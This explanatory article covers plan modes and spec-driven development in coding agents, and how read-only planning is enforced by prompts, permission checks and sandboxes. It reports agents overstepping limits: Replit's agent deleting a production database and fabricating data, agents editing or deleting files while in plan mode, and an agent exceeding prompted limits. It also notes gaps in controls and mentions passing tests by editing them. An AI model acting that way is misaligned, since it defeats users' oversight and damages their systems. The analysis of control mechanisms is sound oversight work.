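# Plan Modes and Spec-Driven Development in Coding Agents

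## Coding agents and why they were given a planning step

A coding agent is a language model running in a loop with tools for reading files, editing files and running commands. A programmer describes a task in ordinary words, such as fixing a bug or adding a page to a website, and the agent changes the code itself. Since mid-2025, the makers of several coding agents have added a planning step before the coding. In a plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a plan, and it is supposed to leave the code unchanged until the user approves. In spec-driven development, a written specification of what the software must do comes first, and the plans and task lists based on it guide the coding. Anthropic's Claude Code, the code editor Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI have plan modes, while Amazon's code editor Kiro and GitHub's toolkit Spec Kit start from specifications.

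The value of such a plan depends on what the agent does after the user approves it, which depends on how the agent works.

### The loop

The model produces only text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that makes it an agent by passing it text and running or refusing its tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to do something, such as run a command or open a file. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model. On each turn, the harness sends the model the user's request, a description of the tools and everything that has happened so far. The model replies with prose, a tool call or both. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

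Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows one small job, in which the user asks for a fix to the failing tests in auth.ts. On the first turn the model runs the test suite, and three tests fail. On the second it reads the file and its tests. On the third it edits the file and reruns the tests, and all three pass. On the fourth it tells the user that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. Nobody wrote a plan. The model chose what to edit on the third turn, based on what it had read on the second, and the user learned of the choice afterwards. The model could also have made the tests pass by editing the tests themselves, and the user could not have told the difference from a final message saying that they passed.

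The model has no memory between turns. It works only from its context window, the limited span of text it can process at once, which holds the conversation, opened files, command output and the user's standing instructions. The window does not reset during a session, so it fills up, and one large file can take thousands of tokens (the word fragments used to measure text). Near the limit, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing older messages with a summary. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the summary keeps the user's requests and key code snippets but may omit detailed instructions from early in the session. Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a project file that the harness includes with every request.

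A plan nearly always comes early in a session. If it exists only in the conversation, the agent may later be working from a summary of what the user approved if the job is long. A plan saved to a file remains available, but it affects the next step only if the agent rereads the file or the harness puts the text back into the context window.

The harness also controls which tool calls go through. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before file edits and shell commands. If the user refuses, the model receives the refusal as the result of its call, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Because each prompt covers a single action, a user who has reviewed and approved forty edits may still have no clear idea of the overall design.

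Anthropic has meanwhile been moving away from prompts for single actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that sessions on the company's individual and team subscriptions would start in a mode where a separate classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, reviews most actions in the user's place. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in its own tests. Where prompts for single actions are removed, plan approval becomes one of the few points at which the product still waits for a person.

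An agent's trajectory is the full record of its steps on one task, with every message, tool call and result in order. Claude Code calls this record a transcript and saves it in a plain text file on the user's machine. Anyone studying plans can compare a plan with the trajectory to see whether the agent did what it proposed.

### From a separate planner to one trained model

Earlier systems separated planning from acting. In a typical agent of 2023, one call to a language model turned the user's goal into a numbered list of steps. Ordinary code then passed the first step to another call, the executor, which had the tools and a short prompt about that step. A third call might check the result or reorder the remaining steps. Programmers called the code around these calls scaffolding, and they needed it because the models of the time tended to lose track of the task after a handful of actions.

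In this kind of scaffold, the plan determined which steps the executor was given, so a person could change what happened next by deleting a step. The executor could still do a step badly or do something else under its name. Relying on the list was also a weakness, because the planner often wrote it before any part of the system had opened the relevant files. If the executor ran into a mistake in one of the steps, it could not change the list unless the programmer had built a way to return to the planner.

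Most current coding agents have dropped this division and use one model for the whole job. The model's maker trains it end-to-end by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. "End-to-end" means that each attempt covers the entire task. The model starts with a code repository and a bug report, makes perhaps dozens of tool calls, and gets its score at the end, for instance based on whether the finished code passes a set of tests. Training then adjusts everything that led to the result, including which files the model opened, how it reasoned, what it edited and when it stopped. In the pure form of this method, a good plan gets no separate score. AI companies publish little about their exact recipes, however, and some probably grade intermediate steps as well.

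Current models can reason step by step before they act, which Anthropic calls extended thinking. Much of what a planner used to write down in advance now appears in this reasoning, one piece at a time. For example, a model might decide to check the test first, suspect the token comparison, and choose to leave the database alone. Each tool result can overturn the previous piece. Anthropic describes the model as using the result of each step to decide what the next one requires, and correcting course as it goes. The whole plan never exists at any one moment, so the user has nothing to approve.

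Some people who build these products consider that progress. According to the second-hand summary *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, Cherny, who created Claude Code, believes a product should expose the model, keep scaffolding to a minimum and let the model choose its own sequence of tools.

Training that scores an agent on the outcome rewards it for following a plan it showed the user only to the extent that doing so helps the task succeed. If a better route appears halfway through, the score favours that route, whatever the user approved. Makers also train their models to follow instructions, which encourages them to keep to the plan. Experiments are needed to show how the two pressures balance.

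### Why the makers put a plan back

Makers of coding agents added an explicit planning step mostly because users cannot see the model's reasoning and, in a one-line request, tell it very little. These reasons apply even if the model plans well enough by itself, which can make an explicit plan look like a step backwards.

The first reason for a planning step is to catch the agent's wrong assumptions. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, the post that launched Spec Kit, explains that a request like "add photo sharing to my app" leaves the model to guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements. Some guesses will be wrong, and the user often finds out only deep into the implementation. Swaminathan and Singh describe the same problem in *Introducing Kiro*, where a prototype works but its owner doesn't know what the model assumed while building it. When asked for a product review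 system, Kiro lists requirements for viewing, creating, filtering and rating reviews, so that the user can object to any of them before the code is written. Gemini CLI's plan mode includes a tool for asking the user questions, which Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) present in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* as the alternative to guessing.

Planning is also meant to make code review easier. An agent can change a thousand lines in minutes, and a person still has to read them. GitHub breaks the work into small tasks that the agent can implement and test in isolation, so the developer reviews one focused change at a time. A plan also takes far less time to read than the resulting code, but this helps only if the code does what the plan describes, which the launch posts take for granted.

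A third complaint is that decisions made in the chat get lost. A user and an agent can settle dozens of matters in an afternoon, but when the session ends, those decisions remain in a log that is unlikely to be reopened. Swaminathan and Singh complain that the developer guided the agent throughout and yet has no documentation of those decisions. GitHub extends the complaint to organisational rules kept in someone's head, an unread wiki or scattered Slack conversations, and wants them in the specification, where the agent can use them. Compaction makes the problem worse within a single session, since the early instructions are the most likely to be lost.

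Fear of damage was another reason for adding a planning step. Sawers (2025), in *From vibe coding to vibe planning*, links the spread of read-only modes to a July 2025 incident at Replit, a company whose AI builds applications from prompts. According to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, Replit's agent ignored a code freeze, fabricated data and deleted a production database. Replit recovered the data, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a mode for planning and chat only. Claude Code can undo file edits because it takes a snapshot before each one, but Anthropic warns that snapshots don't cover actions on remote databases or deployments, so those have to be checked beforehand.

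Users had been improvising this for some time. One Claude Code user whom Sawers quotes used to begin or end his prompts with an instruction to only make suggestions and not to code. He found that this generally worked, though the format of the suggestions was inconsistent.

In *Introducing Plan Mode*, Smith (2025) writes that most new features at Cursor now begin with a plan from the agent and that this has significantly improved the code. If so, a plan helps the model as well as the user. But Smith gives no figures, and neither do the launch posts for Kiro, Spec Kit and Gemini CLI. These posts show what problems their makers were trying to fix, but we need other evidence to tell whether planning fixes them.

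### The first releases

The explicit planning step reached five well-known tools within about nine months.

| Date | Release |
| --- | --- |
| By 9 June 2025 (probable) | Plan mode in Claude Code |
| 14 July 2025 | Kiro, as a free preview |
| 2 September 2025 | Spec Kit, as open-source software |
| 30 September 2025 | Plan mode in Cursor, as a beta setting; full announcement on 7 October |
| 11 March 2026 | Plan mode in Gemini CLI, on by default for all users |

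Anthropic's changelog never announces Claude Code's plan mode, so the feature's release date has to be inferred. The changelog first mentions it on 24 June 2025, with "Improvements to plan mode", which implies an earlier release. Sawers, writing in July, places the release in June, in version 1.0.16. The changelog's 9 June entry matches the entry for version 1.0.17 in ClaudeLog's *Claude Code Release Notes*, a third-party list. So if Sawers has the version right, plan mode was out by 9 June.

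The other dates are firmer. Kiro's blog index lists its launch post under 14 July, and SiliconANGLE (2025) covered the launch the same day. In *Planning Mode Feature*, Milich (2025) announced on Cursor's forum on 30 September that the mode was available in beta and asked for feedback. Users there had been requesting a "planner mode", "architect mode" and "plan act mode" since at least early 2025.

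Claude Code was already moving towards a visible plan before June. By 2 April 2025, its changelog included advice to use the word "think" when asking for a plan, which made the model reason more. On 30 April, Claude Code added a to-do list to help the agent stay on track. Plan mode added a pause for the user's approval.

In all five tools, the approved plan goes back to an integrated agent, which both plans and acts, though the model that carries out the plan is not always the one that wrote it. Since August 2025, Claude Code has offered a setting that uses Opus, Anthropic's stronger model, in plan mode and Sonnet for everything else, and Gemini CLI sends its planning to Google's Pro models. Even so, these tools separate planning from execution less than the old scaffolds, where code fed the executor one step at a time, and much less than Eric Drexler's open agency model, which divides proposing,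 judging and executing plans among separate systems and people. The executing model has similar training to the planning model, receives the plan as text in its context window, and keeps planning before every action, so it could have worked without an approved plan. This raises the question of what an approved plan ensures when the planner and executor are the same or similar models.

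## What a plan mode does, step by step

Suppose a developer maintains a web service whose users log in with an email address and a password. An attacker can try thousands of passwords against one account, so she wants her coding agent, Claude Code, to limit login attempts, and she asks it for a plan before any code. The steps in this example follow Anthropic's documentation and two outside readings of the product's code, which cover parts of the mode that users don't see.

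### Entering the mode

Claude Code always runs in a permission mode, which determines which actions it can take without asking the user. The modes include manual mode and auto mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that another, accept-edits mode, lets the agent edit files and run common file commands such as moving and copying. Plan mode allows reads and, where auto mode is available, any shell commands the classifier approves.

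The developer can press Shift+Tab until the status bar shows plan mode, which takes three presses if her session started in auto mode. She can also type "/plan" before her request. A team can make plan mode the default for every terminal session in a project.

The agent can also enter plan mode itself by calling the EnterPlanMode tool, which Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists as needing no permission. That seems reasonable, since entering plan mode only reduces the agent's rights. How readily the agent plans depends on the tool's description, which apparently has two versions. *Plan Mode*, a chapter of an unofficial book based on a restored copy of Claude Code's source, reports that the version for outside users favours planning for anything but simple tasks. For example, the agent would plan before adding a delete button, because the work involves a confirmation dialogue and a call to the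 server. Under the version for Anthropic's staff, it would start coding straight away, because the way to do it is clear. The book's explanation, that outside users need more protection from extensive rework, is a guess about motives. *Plan Mode* also reports that the user confirms the agent's switch, a step missing from Anthropic's table.

When plan mode starts, the harness adds a message to the conversation. The message, which the programmer Armin Ronacher looked up for *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), tells the model that the user doesn't want it to execute yet and that it must not edit anything except the plan file. It then sets out phases: understand the request, design an approach, review the design against the request, and write the final plan. Since the model could lose track of these instructions in a long session, the harness repeats them. According to *Plan Mode*,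 every fifth reminder contains the full instructions, and the ones between are a single line.

Anthropic says that edits stay blocked until the user approves a plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has enabled the option to bypass permissions. The software may enforce this block, or the model may simply be following the message.

### Reading and asking

The agent now uses its usual loop to gather information. It opens the code that handles logins, searches for other places that check passwords, and reads the configuration and existing tests. If it tries to run a shell command, the classifier normally decides whether to allow it. Without auto mode, the developer gets a prompt for any command outside a built-in read-only set.

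In a large project, the instructions also have the model start subagents, which are copies of an agent with their own context windows. *Plan Mode* describes up to three of them exploring the code at once, followed by one or more that draft a design. A subagent returns only its final report, and Anthropic notes that the steps behind it never appear in the parent conversation. The planning agent may therefore be working partly from summaries. If a report leaves out a second login route for the mobile app, for example, nothing in the main conversation reveals the omission. The instructions partly make up for this by telling the main agent to read the critical files itself before it finishes the plan.

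When the agent needs a decision from the user, it can call a tool that shows multiple-choice questions. Here it asks whether to count attempts per account or per internet address. The developer picks "per account" and types that five attempts in fifteen minutes should be enough. By default, a question stays open until she answers, but she can set a timeout of one, five or ten minutes, after which the agent proceeds on its own judgement. According to Anthropic, plan approval has no timeout.

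The source code contains a second set of planning instructions, which *Plan Mode* calls the interview workflow and which Anthropic's own staff always get. Under these, the agent looks quickly at a few files, writes a skeleton plan and asks its first questions, then alternates between exploring, updating the plan and asking more. It should never ask what it could find out by reading the code, and its questions should focus on requirements, preferences and trade-offs. In the standard workflow, the agent explores thoroughly and submits a finished plan, so the user gives most of her input at the end. In both workflows, the model can ask about a decision only if it recognises it as one. In this session it asked what to count but not where to keep the count.

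### The plan file

The agent writes its plan to a Markdown file in a folder in the user's home directory, outside the project. The file's name is made of random words, such as brave-fox.md. Users can change a setting to move the folder into the project, where colleagues can see it.

Ronacher found that the plan is only text. The harness can display the file and pass it on, but it has no separate list of files or steps that ordinary software could compare with the agent's later actions. According to the instructions he quotes, the plan should be quick to scan but detailed enough to execute, and should include the paths of the critical files. It should give only the recommended approach, so a reader of the file can't tell what other designs, if any, the agent considered.

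The plan for the login limit looks like this:

> **Limit login attempts**
>
> Allow five login attempts per account in fifteen minutes, then refuse more until the window ends.
>
> 1. `auth/login.py`: call the limiter in the login handler before checking the password.
> 2. `auth/rate_limit.py` (new module): count attempts per account.
> 3. `config.py`: add settings for the attempt limit and window length.
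> 4. `tests/test_login.py`: check that a sixth attempt within fifteen minutes fails.

The developer can check this in half a minute. It names four files, it gives the numbers she asked for, and it includes a test. It is also silent on four matters:

- **Where the service stores the counters.** In the memory of a single server, they vanish at every restart. In a database, all servers share them.
- **What happens if that store fails.** The service can let everyone try to log in without a limit, or it can lock everyone out.
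- **Which error the user sees.** A message that the account is locked helps a confused customer, but may also confirm to an attacker that the account exists.
- **Whether administrators are exempt.** An attacker who knows an administrator's email address could otherwise keep that person locked out.

The agent can't leave these questions open in the code. A program that counts attempts has to keep the count somewhere, and administrators get no exemption unless someone writes one.

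### The approval screen

When the agent considers the plan finished, it calls a tool named ExitPlanMode. The harness reads the plan from a file on disk, not from the call, and shows it to the user with a prompt underneath. Because the agent decides when to make the call, the prompt can appear at odd moments. Ronacher has seen it appear with an error message that there was no plan.

Anthropic lists these choices:

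| Choice | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Yes, and use auto mode | Approves the plan; the classifier reviews actions from then on |
| Yes, manually approve edits | Approves the plan; the user reviews each edit |
| No, keep planning | Stays in plan mode; the user tells the agent what to change |

The first choice varies. If auto mode is unavailable, the choice is to accept edits automatically. If the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled, it is to switch to bypassing permissions, with no further prompts. Approving the same plan can therefore give the agent quite different permissions, depending on how the session began.

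The developer can also press Ctrl+G to open the plan in her text editor and change it before the agent proceeds. If she decides the counters belong in the database, she can add a line saying so, which is quicker than explaining the change and waiting for a new draft. Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but at the approval prompt it approves the plan, so a user who wants to leave without approving has to press Esc first.

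Ronacher regards the approval screen, which only the built-in tool brings up, as the one part of plan mode that users can't easily reproduce. Anyone can ask an agent to write a plan to a file and wait, and he prefers to work that way, with a file he can see and edit.

Users reject many plans, especially long ones. A source code comment reproduced in the chapter *Plan Mode* gives figures for the two weeks ending 2 March 2026, with a sample size of 26.3 million. The median plan had 4,906 characters, perhaps 800 words. Users rejected about 20% of plans under 2,000 characters and 50% of those over 20,000, with the rate rising steadily in between. Anthropic was using these figures as the baseline for an experiment with shorter plans, one version of which set a hard limit of 40 lines. The figures can't establish the chapter's conclusion that longer plans aren't better, because long plans presumably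 go with large or unclear tasks, where users have more to object to. They also don't show whether users read the plans they accepted.

Sometimes the approver is another agent. Claude Code can run a team of agents under a lead agent. If the team requires plans, a member sends its plan to the lead's mailbox and waits for an answer. A member that plans without being required to needs no approval.

### What execution starts with

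The developer chooses "Yes, and use auto mode". Plan mode ends, and the agent can edit again.

The plan returns to the model as the result of its ExitPlanMode call. In the code that *Plan Mode* quotes, this result contains a message that the user has approved the plan and the model can start coding, a suggestion to update the to-do list, the path of the saved file for later reference, and then the full plan. If the user edited the plan in the web interface, the heading above it indicates this. The text is added to the context window with everything else, and the model decides what goes on the to-do list.

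The text on the user's screen can in principle differ from the text the model receives, because programmers can attach scripts, called hooks, that run after a tool call and change its result. In cloud sessions of Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products, a hook could replace the plan after approval until November 2026. Anthropic says the model has read the original plan since then.

By default, the planning conversation carries over too. The model still has the files it read, the developer's answers and the alternatives it dropped. If she mentioned in passing that the service runs on three servers, the model can use that when it decides where to store the counters, even though the plan doesn't mention it. With a setting turned on, the approval screen also lets her approve the plan and clear the planning context. According to an issue in nhcarrigan's Hikari Desktop project, Claude Code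 showed this option to everyone until version 2.1.81 hid it by default. Clearing the context leaves more room for the work and postpones compaction. But the plan file then has to include everything that matters, and the model loses the remark about the three servers.

The choice at the approval screen also sets the permission mode. *Plan Mode* describes the harness restoring the mode the user was in before planning, but in Anthropic's current documentation each approval option sets its own. That mode applies to the session, and the plan doesn't set its limits. Accept-edits mode, for instance, covers every file in the working directory, so a user who chooses it when approving a plan for four files also lets the agent edit the rest of the project without asking. The classifier in auto mode blocks actions that go beyond the user's request or reach systems it doesn't recognise, but editing a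 fifth file in the same project doesn't clearly do either. In manual mode, the user would see that edit and could refuse it.

Anthropic notes that auto mode also nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although the model still asks if the prompt explicitly relies on it doing so. In the login task, the agent reaches the question of where to store the counters only when it writes the new module, after the developer has picked a mode that discourages it from asking her.

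If she uses the setting that switches from Opus to Sonnet after planning, Sonnet executes a plan it didn't write. If the context is also cleared, Sonnet has little to work from except the text of the plan and standing instructions such as CLAUDE.md.

The rest of the session is ordinary. The agent edits the login handler, writes the module, adds the settings, runs the tests and reports that it has finished. One run might keep the counters in memory and another in the database, and both would match the plan. If the developer doesn't like the result, she can go back into plan mode, where the harness prompts the model to look at the existing plan first.

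### Cursor, Gemini CLI and Kiro

Other products follow the same cycle but differ in how the plan gets from one stage to the next. The table compares Claude Code with the modes described in Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the Gemini CLI launch post by Kipruto and colleagues, and Kiro's *Plan agent*. Kiro's Plan agent is part of its command-line tool and is separate from its specification workflow.

| Product | Who starts planning | Form of the plan | Approval | What execution receives |
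| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | User or agent | File in the home directory | Yes, with a choice of permission mode, or keep planning | Plan text, plus the conversation unless the user clears it |
| Cursor | User, sometimes at Cursor's suggestion | Editable file, in the home directory unless the user moves it | Click to build | The plan; the documentation gives no further detail |
| Gemini CLI | User, by command, shortcut or plain request | The agent's own internal plan file | User reviews the strategy, then moves to a mode that can edit | Not described in the launch post |
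| Kiro (command line) | User | Text in the chat | Yes or no | The complete plan, passed to the agent in use before planning |

Kiro separates the stages most clearly. Its planner is a distinct agent that can't write files, so the plan exists only in the conversation until the user approves it by answering "y". In Kiro's example, the executing agent then receives the plan as a new prompt that begins with an instruction to implement it. Pressing Shift+Tab only returns the user to the previous agent, whereas the same key at Claude Code's approval screen starts the work. Kiro's troubleshooting advice covers cases where the plan doesn't reach the executing agent.

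The products also differ in what the planner can look at. Gemini CLI's planner can use read-only connections to outside services, so for the login task it could inspect the structure of the service's database before proposing a plan. Kiro's planner can search the web but can't use such connections, so it would have to rely on the code and the developer's answers.

If the agent builds the wrong thing, Cursor recommends undoing the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again, which it considers often faster than correcting the agent with further prompts. For the login limit, the developer would add a line about the counters and let the agent write all four files again. The agent should follow the added line, but it would also make new choices about anything the plan still doesn't mention, so an error message the developer was happy with the first time could change.

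## Read-only planning: asked of the model or imposed by the software

In plan mode, the software can block edits, or it can just send the model a message telling it not to make them. The user sees the same screen in both cases until the model tries to edit.

Instruction-level enforcement is a rule stated to the model, which may or may not follow it. Harness-level enforcement is a rule that the software applies whatever the model tries to do. The way to tell which one a product has is to see what happens when the model attempts a forbidden edit. The file changes if the rule is only an instruction, whereas under harness-level enforcement the call fails and the model gets an error message.

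Some controls combine the two. When Claude Code's classifier reviews a shell command, the harness always waits for the verdict, and the model doing the work can't skip the review. But the verdict comes from another model, which can be wrong. A permission prompt works the same way, except that a person gives the verdict.

### Five mechanisms, from weakest to strongest

The weakest mechanism is an instruction in the prompt. Claude Code's plan-mode message, which Ronacher quotes in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, bans edits, commits, configuration changes and any other change to the system. The message can't guarantee compliance, but its ban can be broad because a model can interpret "any change to the system", a category that a program can't reliably recognise. The ban works as long as the model takes it into account and interprets the user's requests accordingly. If the user types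 "fix the login bug" in plan mode, the model has to treat this as a request for a plan.

Repeated reminders help keep the agent from forgetting its instructions. In the version of Claude Code that *Plan Mode* analyses, the harness schedules reminders by counting the user's messages, not the agent's tool calls. This adds less text, since an agent can make ten calls in a minute, but an agent that explores for an hour after a single message gets no new reminder in that time.

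The harness can also remove the editing tools. Claude Code's helper agent for drafting designs has no tools for editing or writing files, and it can't start other agents. But an agent with a shell can still change files by running commands. The helper appears to have a shell, since its prompt has a long list of commands it must not use.

A permission check before each tool call is more precise. The harness uses the call's name and arguments, such as the file path, to decide whether to run it. An agent can therefore keep its editing tool for the plan file while the harness blocks edits to anything else. This protects against a model that forgets the rule, misreads the request or follows hostile text it found in a file, provided that the harness correctly identifies what the call will do. That is easy for an editing tool, which has to name its target, but much harder for a shell command, which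 may start a script that starts other programs. Anthropic acknowledges that its own check for commands that delete critical directories can miss some and doesn't replace a control in the operating system.

The strongest mechanism is a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a running program can reach. Nobody has to interpret a command beforehand, because the system blocks a forbidden write when it happens, even if the write comes from a program that the command started. But a sandbox can still permit changes to the project. Anthropic's sandbox for shell commands restricts where they can write, but it normally allows writes to the project because the agent is supposed to work there. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command can still delete the working directory. By default, a command can also be retried outside the sandbox if the retry is approved, though a strict setting turns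 this off. To make planning read-only, a sandbox would have to block writes to the project until the plan is approved.

These mechanisms mostly address agents that do more than the user wanted. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes one agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to the model taking initiative in ways the user didn't intend. A reminder may not help much in such cases, because the model has misinterpreted what the user wants rather than lost track of an instruction.

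### How Claude Code's block has changed

When Ronacher examined plan mode in December 2025, he expected the tools to become read-only, but the editing tool was still there and the agent used it to write the plan file. He could see no enforcement beyond the prompt and its reminders. By contrast, *Plan Mode*, which covers version 2.1.88 from spring 2026, reports that the permission system intercepts write operations before they run.

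Both accounts may be right. A tool can be on the model's list and still fail when the model uses it on the wrong file, and Ronacher doesn't report testing this. He also writes that he has always used Claude Code with all permissions granted. Anthropic now says that plan mode's blocks don't apply in terminal sessions like that. If the same was true in December, he was looking at the one setup in which only the prompt kept planning read-only.

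Later release notes show that the block existed but had gaps. According to *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.136*, a copy of the notes for that version, Anthropic fixed a fault where plan mode did not block file writes if the user had a standing rule that allowed them, such as one accepting edits in a folder. Anthropic's *Week 19 · May 4–8, 2026* (2026) dates the fix to that week. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) lists another fix, from August. Some sessions that had ended in plan mode were resuming outside it, so the block would no longer have applied. This happened in the VS Code extension and in some runs without an interactive terminal.

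The harness currently enforces plan mode's blocks, except in interactive terminal sessions where the mode that bypasses permissions is available. A startup option that only adds bypass mode to the modes the user can reach with Shift+Tab is enough to lift the blocks, even if the user never switches to it. In such a session, the harness still instructs the model to plan without editing, but any edit the model attempts runs without a prompt. The blocks remain in place in the VS Code chat panel and in runs without an interactive terminal, even if the bypass option is set. The status bar can therefore show "plan mode on" whether or not the software blocks edits.

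Shell commands follow a different rule from edits, because the classifier that normally reviews them looks mainly for danger. According to Anthropic, it normally blocks actions such as deploying to production and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It normally allows actions such as local file operations in the working directory and installing dependencies the project already declares. Anthropic gives no separate, stricter list for planning. The classifier may well refuse a command that rewrites the login handler before approval, as going beyond the request, but that would be a model's judgement and not a fixed rule. A user who wants something firmer can turn off the classifier for planning and decide on such commands herself.

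### Where other products draw the line

Four other makers describe their planning modes as restrictions on the agent's tools. The table compares the Gemini CLI launch post by Kipruto and colleagues, the documentation for Kiro's command-line planner, Continue's *What is Plan mode?* and Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*. Continue is a coding assistant for code editors, and Snowflake is a data company whose coding agent is called CoCo Desktop. External tools connect an agent to outside services, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

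| Product | Files | Shell commands | External tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini CLI | No changes except to the agent's own plans | The post names only tools for reading and searching | Read-only ones |
| Kiro (command line) | No writing | Read-only commands | None |
| Continue | No creating, editing or deleting | None | All |
| CoCo Desktop | No changes by the agent; the plan is saved as a file in the project | Read-only commands, no installs or builds | Read-only database queries; no general rule given |

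These descriptions come from the tools' makers, and even an accurately described restriction can have bugs in the code that implements it, as Claude Code's release notes show.

### Hard cases for "read-only"

Before planning the login limit, the agent might run the existing tests to see whether they pass. A test run usually writes something, such as a cache, compiled code or made-up users in a test database. Snowflake assigns test runs to its ordinary agent mode, and Continue allows no terminal commands during planning, so their planners can only read the tests. If a login test is already failing, the developer finds out after she has approved the plan. Claude Code lets the classifier or the user decide whether to run the tests, which allows better-informed plans but makes "read-only" approximate. A strict read-only rule is hard to apply even to simple commands. Snowflake lists `git status`,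 which reports what has changed in a project, as read-only, but the command can rewrite Git's internal index file.

Read-only planning is harder to enforce for external tools, because the harness can inspect the request it sends to an outside service but not what the service does with it. A call that looks up a bug report and a call that closes one both consist of a name and some arguments, so the harness relies on someone having labelled the tools correctly. Kiro avoids the problem by banning external tools from planning. According to Continue's documentation, the agent can't make system changes in plan mode but can use all MCP tools. These statements can't both be true if the user has connected a tool that writes.

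When the main agent delegates work, its restrictions have to apply to the helper agent too. *Critical Bug: Task Agents Ignore Plan Mode Write Protect*, a report by a Claude Code user, describes a helper that didn't inherit them and created a roadmap file in the project while the main session was in plan mode. The report calls the fault fully reproducible, but it is one person's account, reposted without any reply from Anthropic, and it concerns a version from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic now says that in auto mode each action of a helper agent goes through the same checks as those of the main session. Snowflake limits planning to read-only research helpers.

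If the agent writes its plan to a file, the planning phase is not strictly read-only, and the harness needs an exemption. Kiro's planner writes no file, so it needs none. Claude Code exempts the current session's own plan files. Cursor has used a wider exemption. In the forum thread *Better access management when agent in different mode*, the user Arya_Bhatt reported that the AI could be "convinced" to write files in plan mode, and proposed that the system allow writing only to plan files. According to the reply, plan mode would now edit only Markdown files, which is less precise than the proposal but "a good step". Documentation, specifications and standing instructions to agents are also usually written in Markdown, so a planning agent could still change texts that guide later work.

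### Agents that edited while planning

Most public complaints about agents ignoring planning modes come from Cursor's forum. In *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, a user running a March 2026 build with Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Cursor implemented a feature while they were planning it. Mohit, replying for Cursor, called it a known issue in which the agent can occasionally make edits in plan mode. He suggested starting a fresh chat, because the constraint is more reliable at the start of a session, and using phrases such as "update the plan to include X".

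The advice reveals something about the mechanism. A permission check doesn't become less reliable as a conversation grows, and the wording of a request makes no difference to it. If the length of the chat matters, the constraint must depend at least partly on the model's attention. Two other threads suggest the same:

- In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, Cursor's reply says that planning mode sometimes ignores its limits, and that similar reports have come in across different models and setups. The user had tried both workarounds without success.
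- In *Plan mode allows editing files still*, the user reports frequent edits with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The reply calls this a serious issue that is already on the company's list, and recommends switching to Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-5, with which plan mode is more stable.

Switching between modes may add to the problem. *Another PLAN-mode disaster* describes a session with Claude Opus 4.5 in which the user switched to agent mode for a small test change, and the program then crashed. After the user switched back to plan mode, the agent edited files and ran build commands. By then, the conversation contained a recent example of the agent editing with permission and an obvious problem to fix.

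In *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed (another new problem)*, a user reports that the agent tried to delete lines from a deployed file. The reminder not to edit had appeared several times, including immediately before the attempt, and the agent had been warned about the same kind of violation minutes earlier. The prompt and reminders did not stop the agent, and the change failed only because the operating system, independently of plan mode, required an administrator's password.

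Forum reports don't show how often this happens, because people don't post about sessions in which the agent made no unwanted edits. There are also no published figures for how many planning sessions end in one. It is unclear whether Cursor's restriction to Markdown files came before or after each incident. The reports do show that models from at least two companies have edited files after being told not to, so an instruction alone doesn't reliably prevent edits.

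### Limits in the prompt and limits in the code

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares asking the model to follow a rule with having the software impose it on the same task, though the rule limits how long an agent works rather than banning edits. An author agent translated parts of MCFM, a particle physics program, from Fortran to C++, a reviewer agent checked the translation, and the pair repeated this for up to five cycles.

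They built this loop twice. In their own harness, CodeScribe, the code capped the number of iterations, meaning calls to the model within one agent's pass. It also restricted the shell to a short list of programs and blocked edits to protected files. In the Claude Code version, the same rules appeared only in the prompts, and the agent had an unrestricted shell. They ran the task eight times in CodeScribe, with three different models, and three times in the Claude Code version.

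In the Claude Code version, the author agent frequently ran past its limit, once reaching 67 iterations against a limit of 30. In CodeScribe, no agent exceeded the limit, because the harness stops making calls at the cap. The models had no apparent reason to resist the limit, but in the prompted version they had to keep count over a long conversation, with no signal when they reached it.

With Anthropic's Opus 5, the enforced version was also cheaper, at $0.95 to $1.07 per translated file against $1.18 and $1.88. Dhruv and colleagues conclude that bounded agents are more efficient, but with the smaller Sonnet 5 the two enforced runs cost more, at $1.94 and $2.09 per file against $1.12 for the single prompted run. Each refusal uses up an iteration, and Sonnet 5 used much of its budget on retries. The comparison is weak, because each of the three Sonnet 5 runs finished only three files and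 the two versions differed in more than enforcement. Still, it suggests that hard limits can raise costs for a model that repeatedly attempts blocked actions.

CodeScribe's agents also adapted when the harness blocked a call. In one case, an agent that couldn't extract data from a table one way used a program on the permitted list instead. This was harmless and got the work done, but a software block applies only to particular calls, so the designer has to work out which other calls lead to the same result. For a planning phase, that means accounting for the shell, the external tools and the helpers as well as the editing tool.

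If the harness blocks all of those routes, the user can be sure that nothing changes before she approves the plan. The developer who rejects a plan for the login limit has nothing to undo, and can send the agent back to revise it as often as she likes. Information can still get out, because a planner that can read every file and fetch web pages may disclose something without changing anything. Once she approves the plan, the harness lifts the block and she loses the assurance that nothing will change.

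## Specifications as the starting point: Kiro, Spec Kit and similar tools

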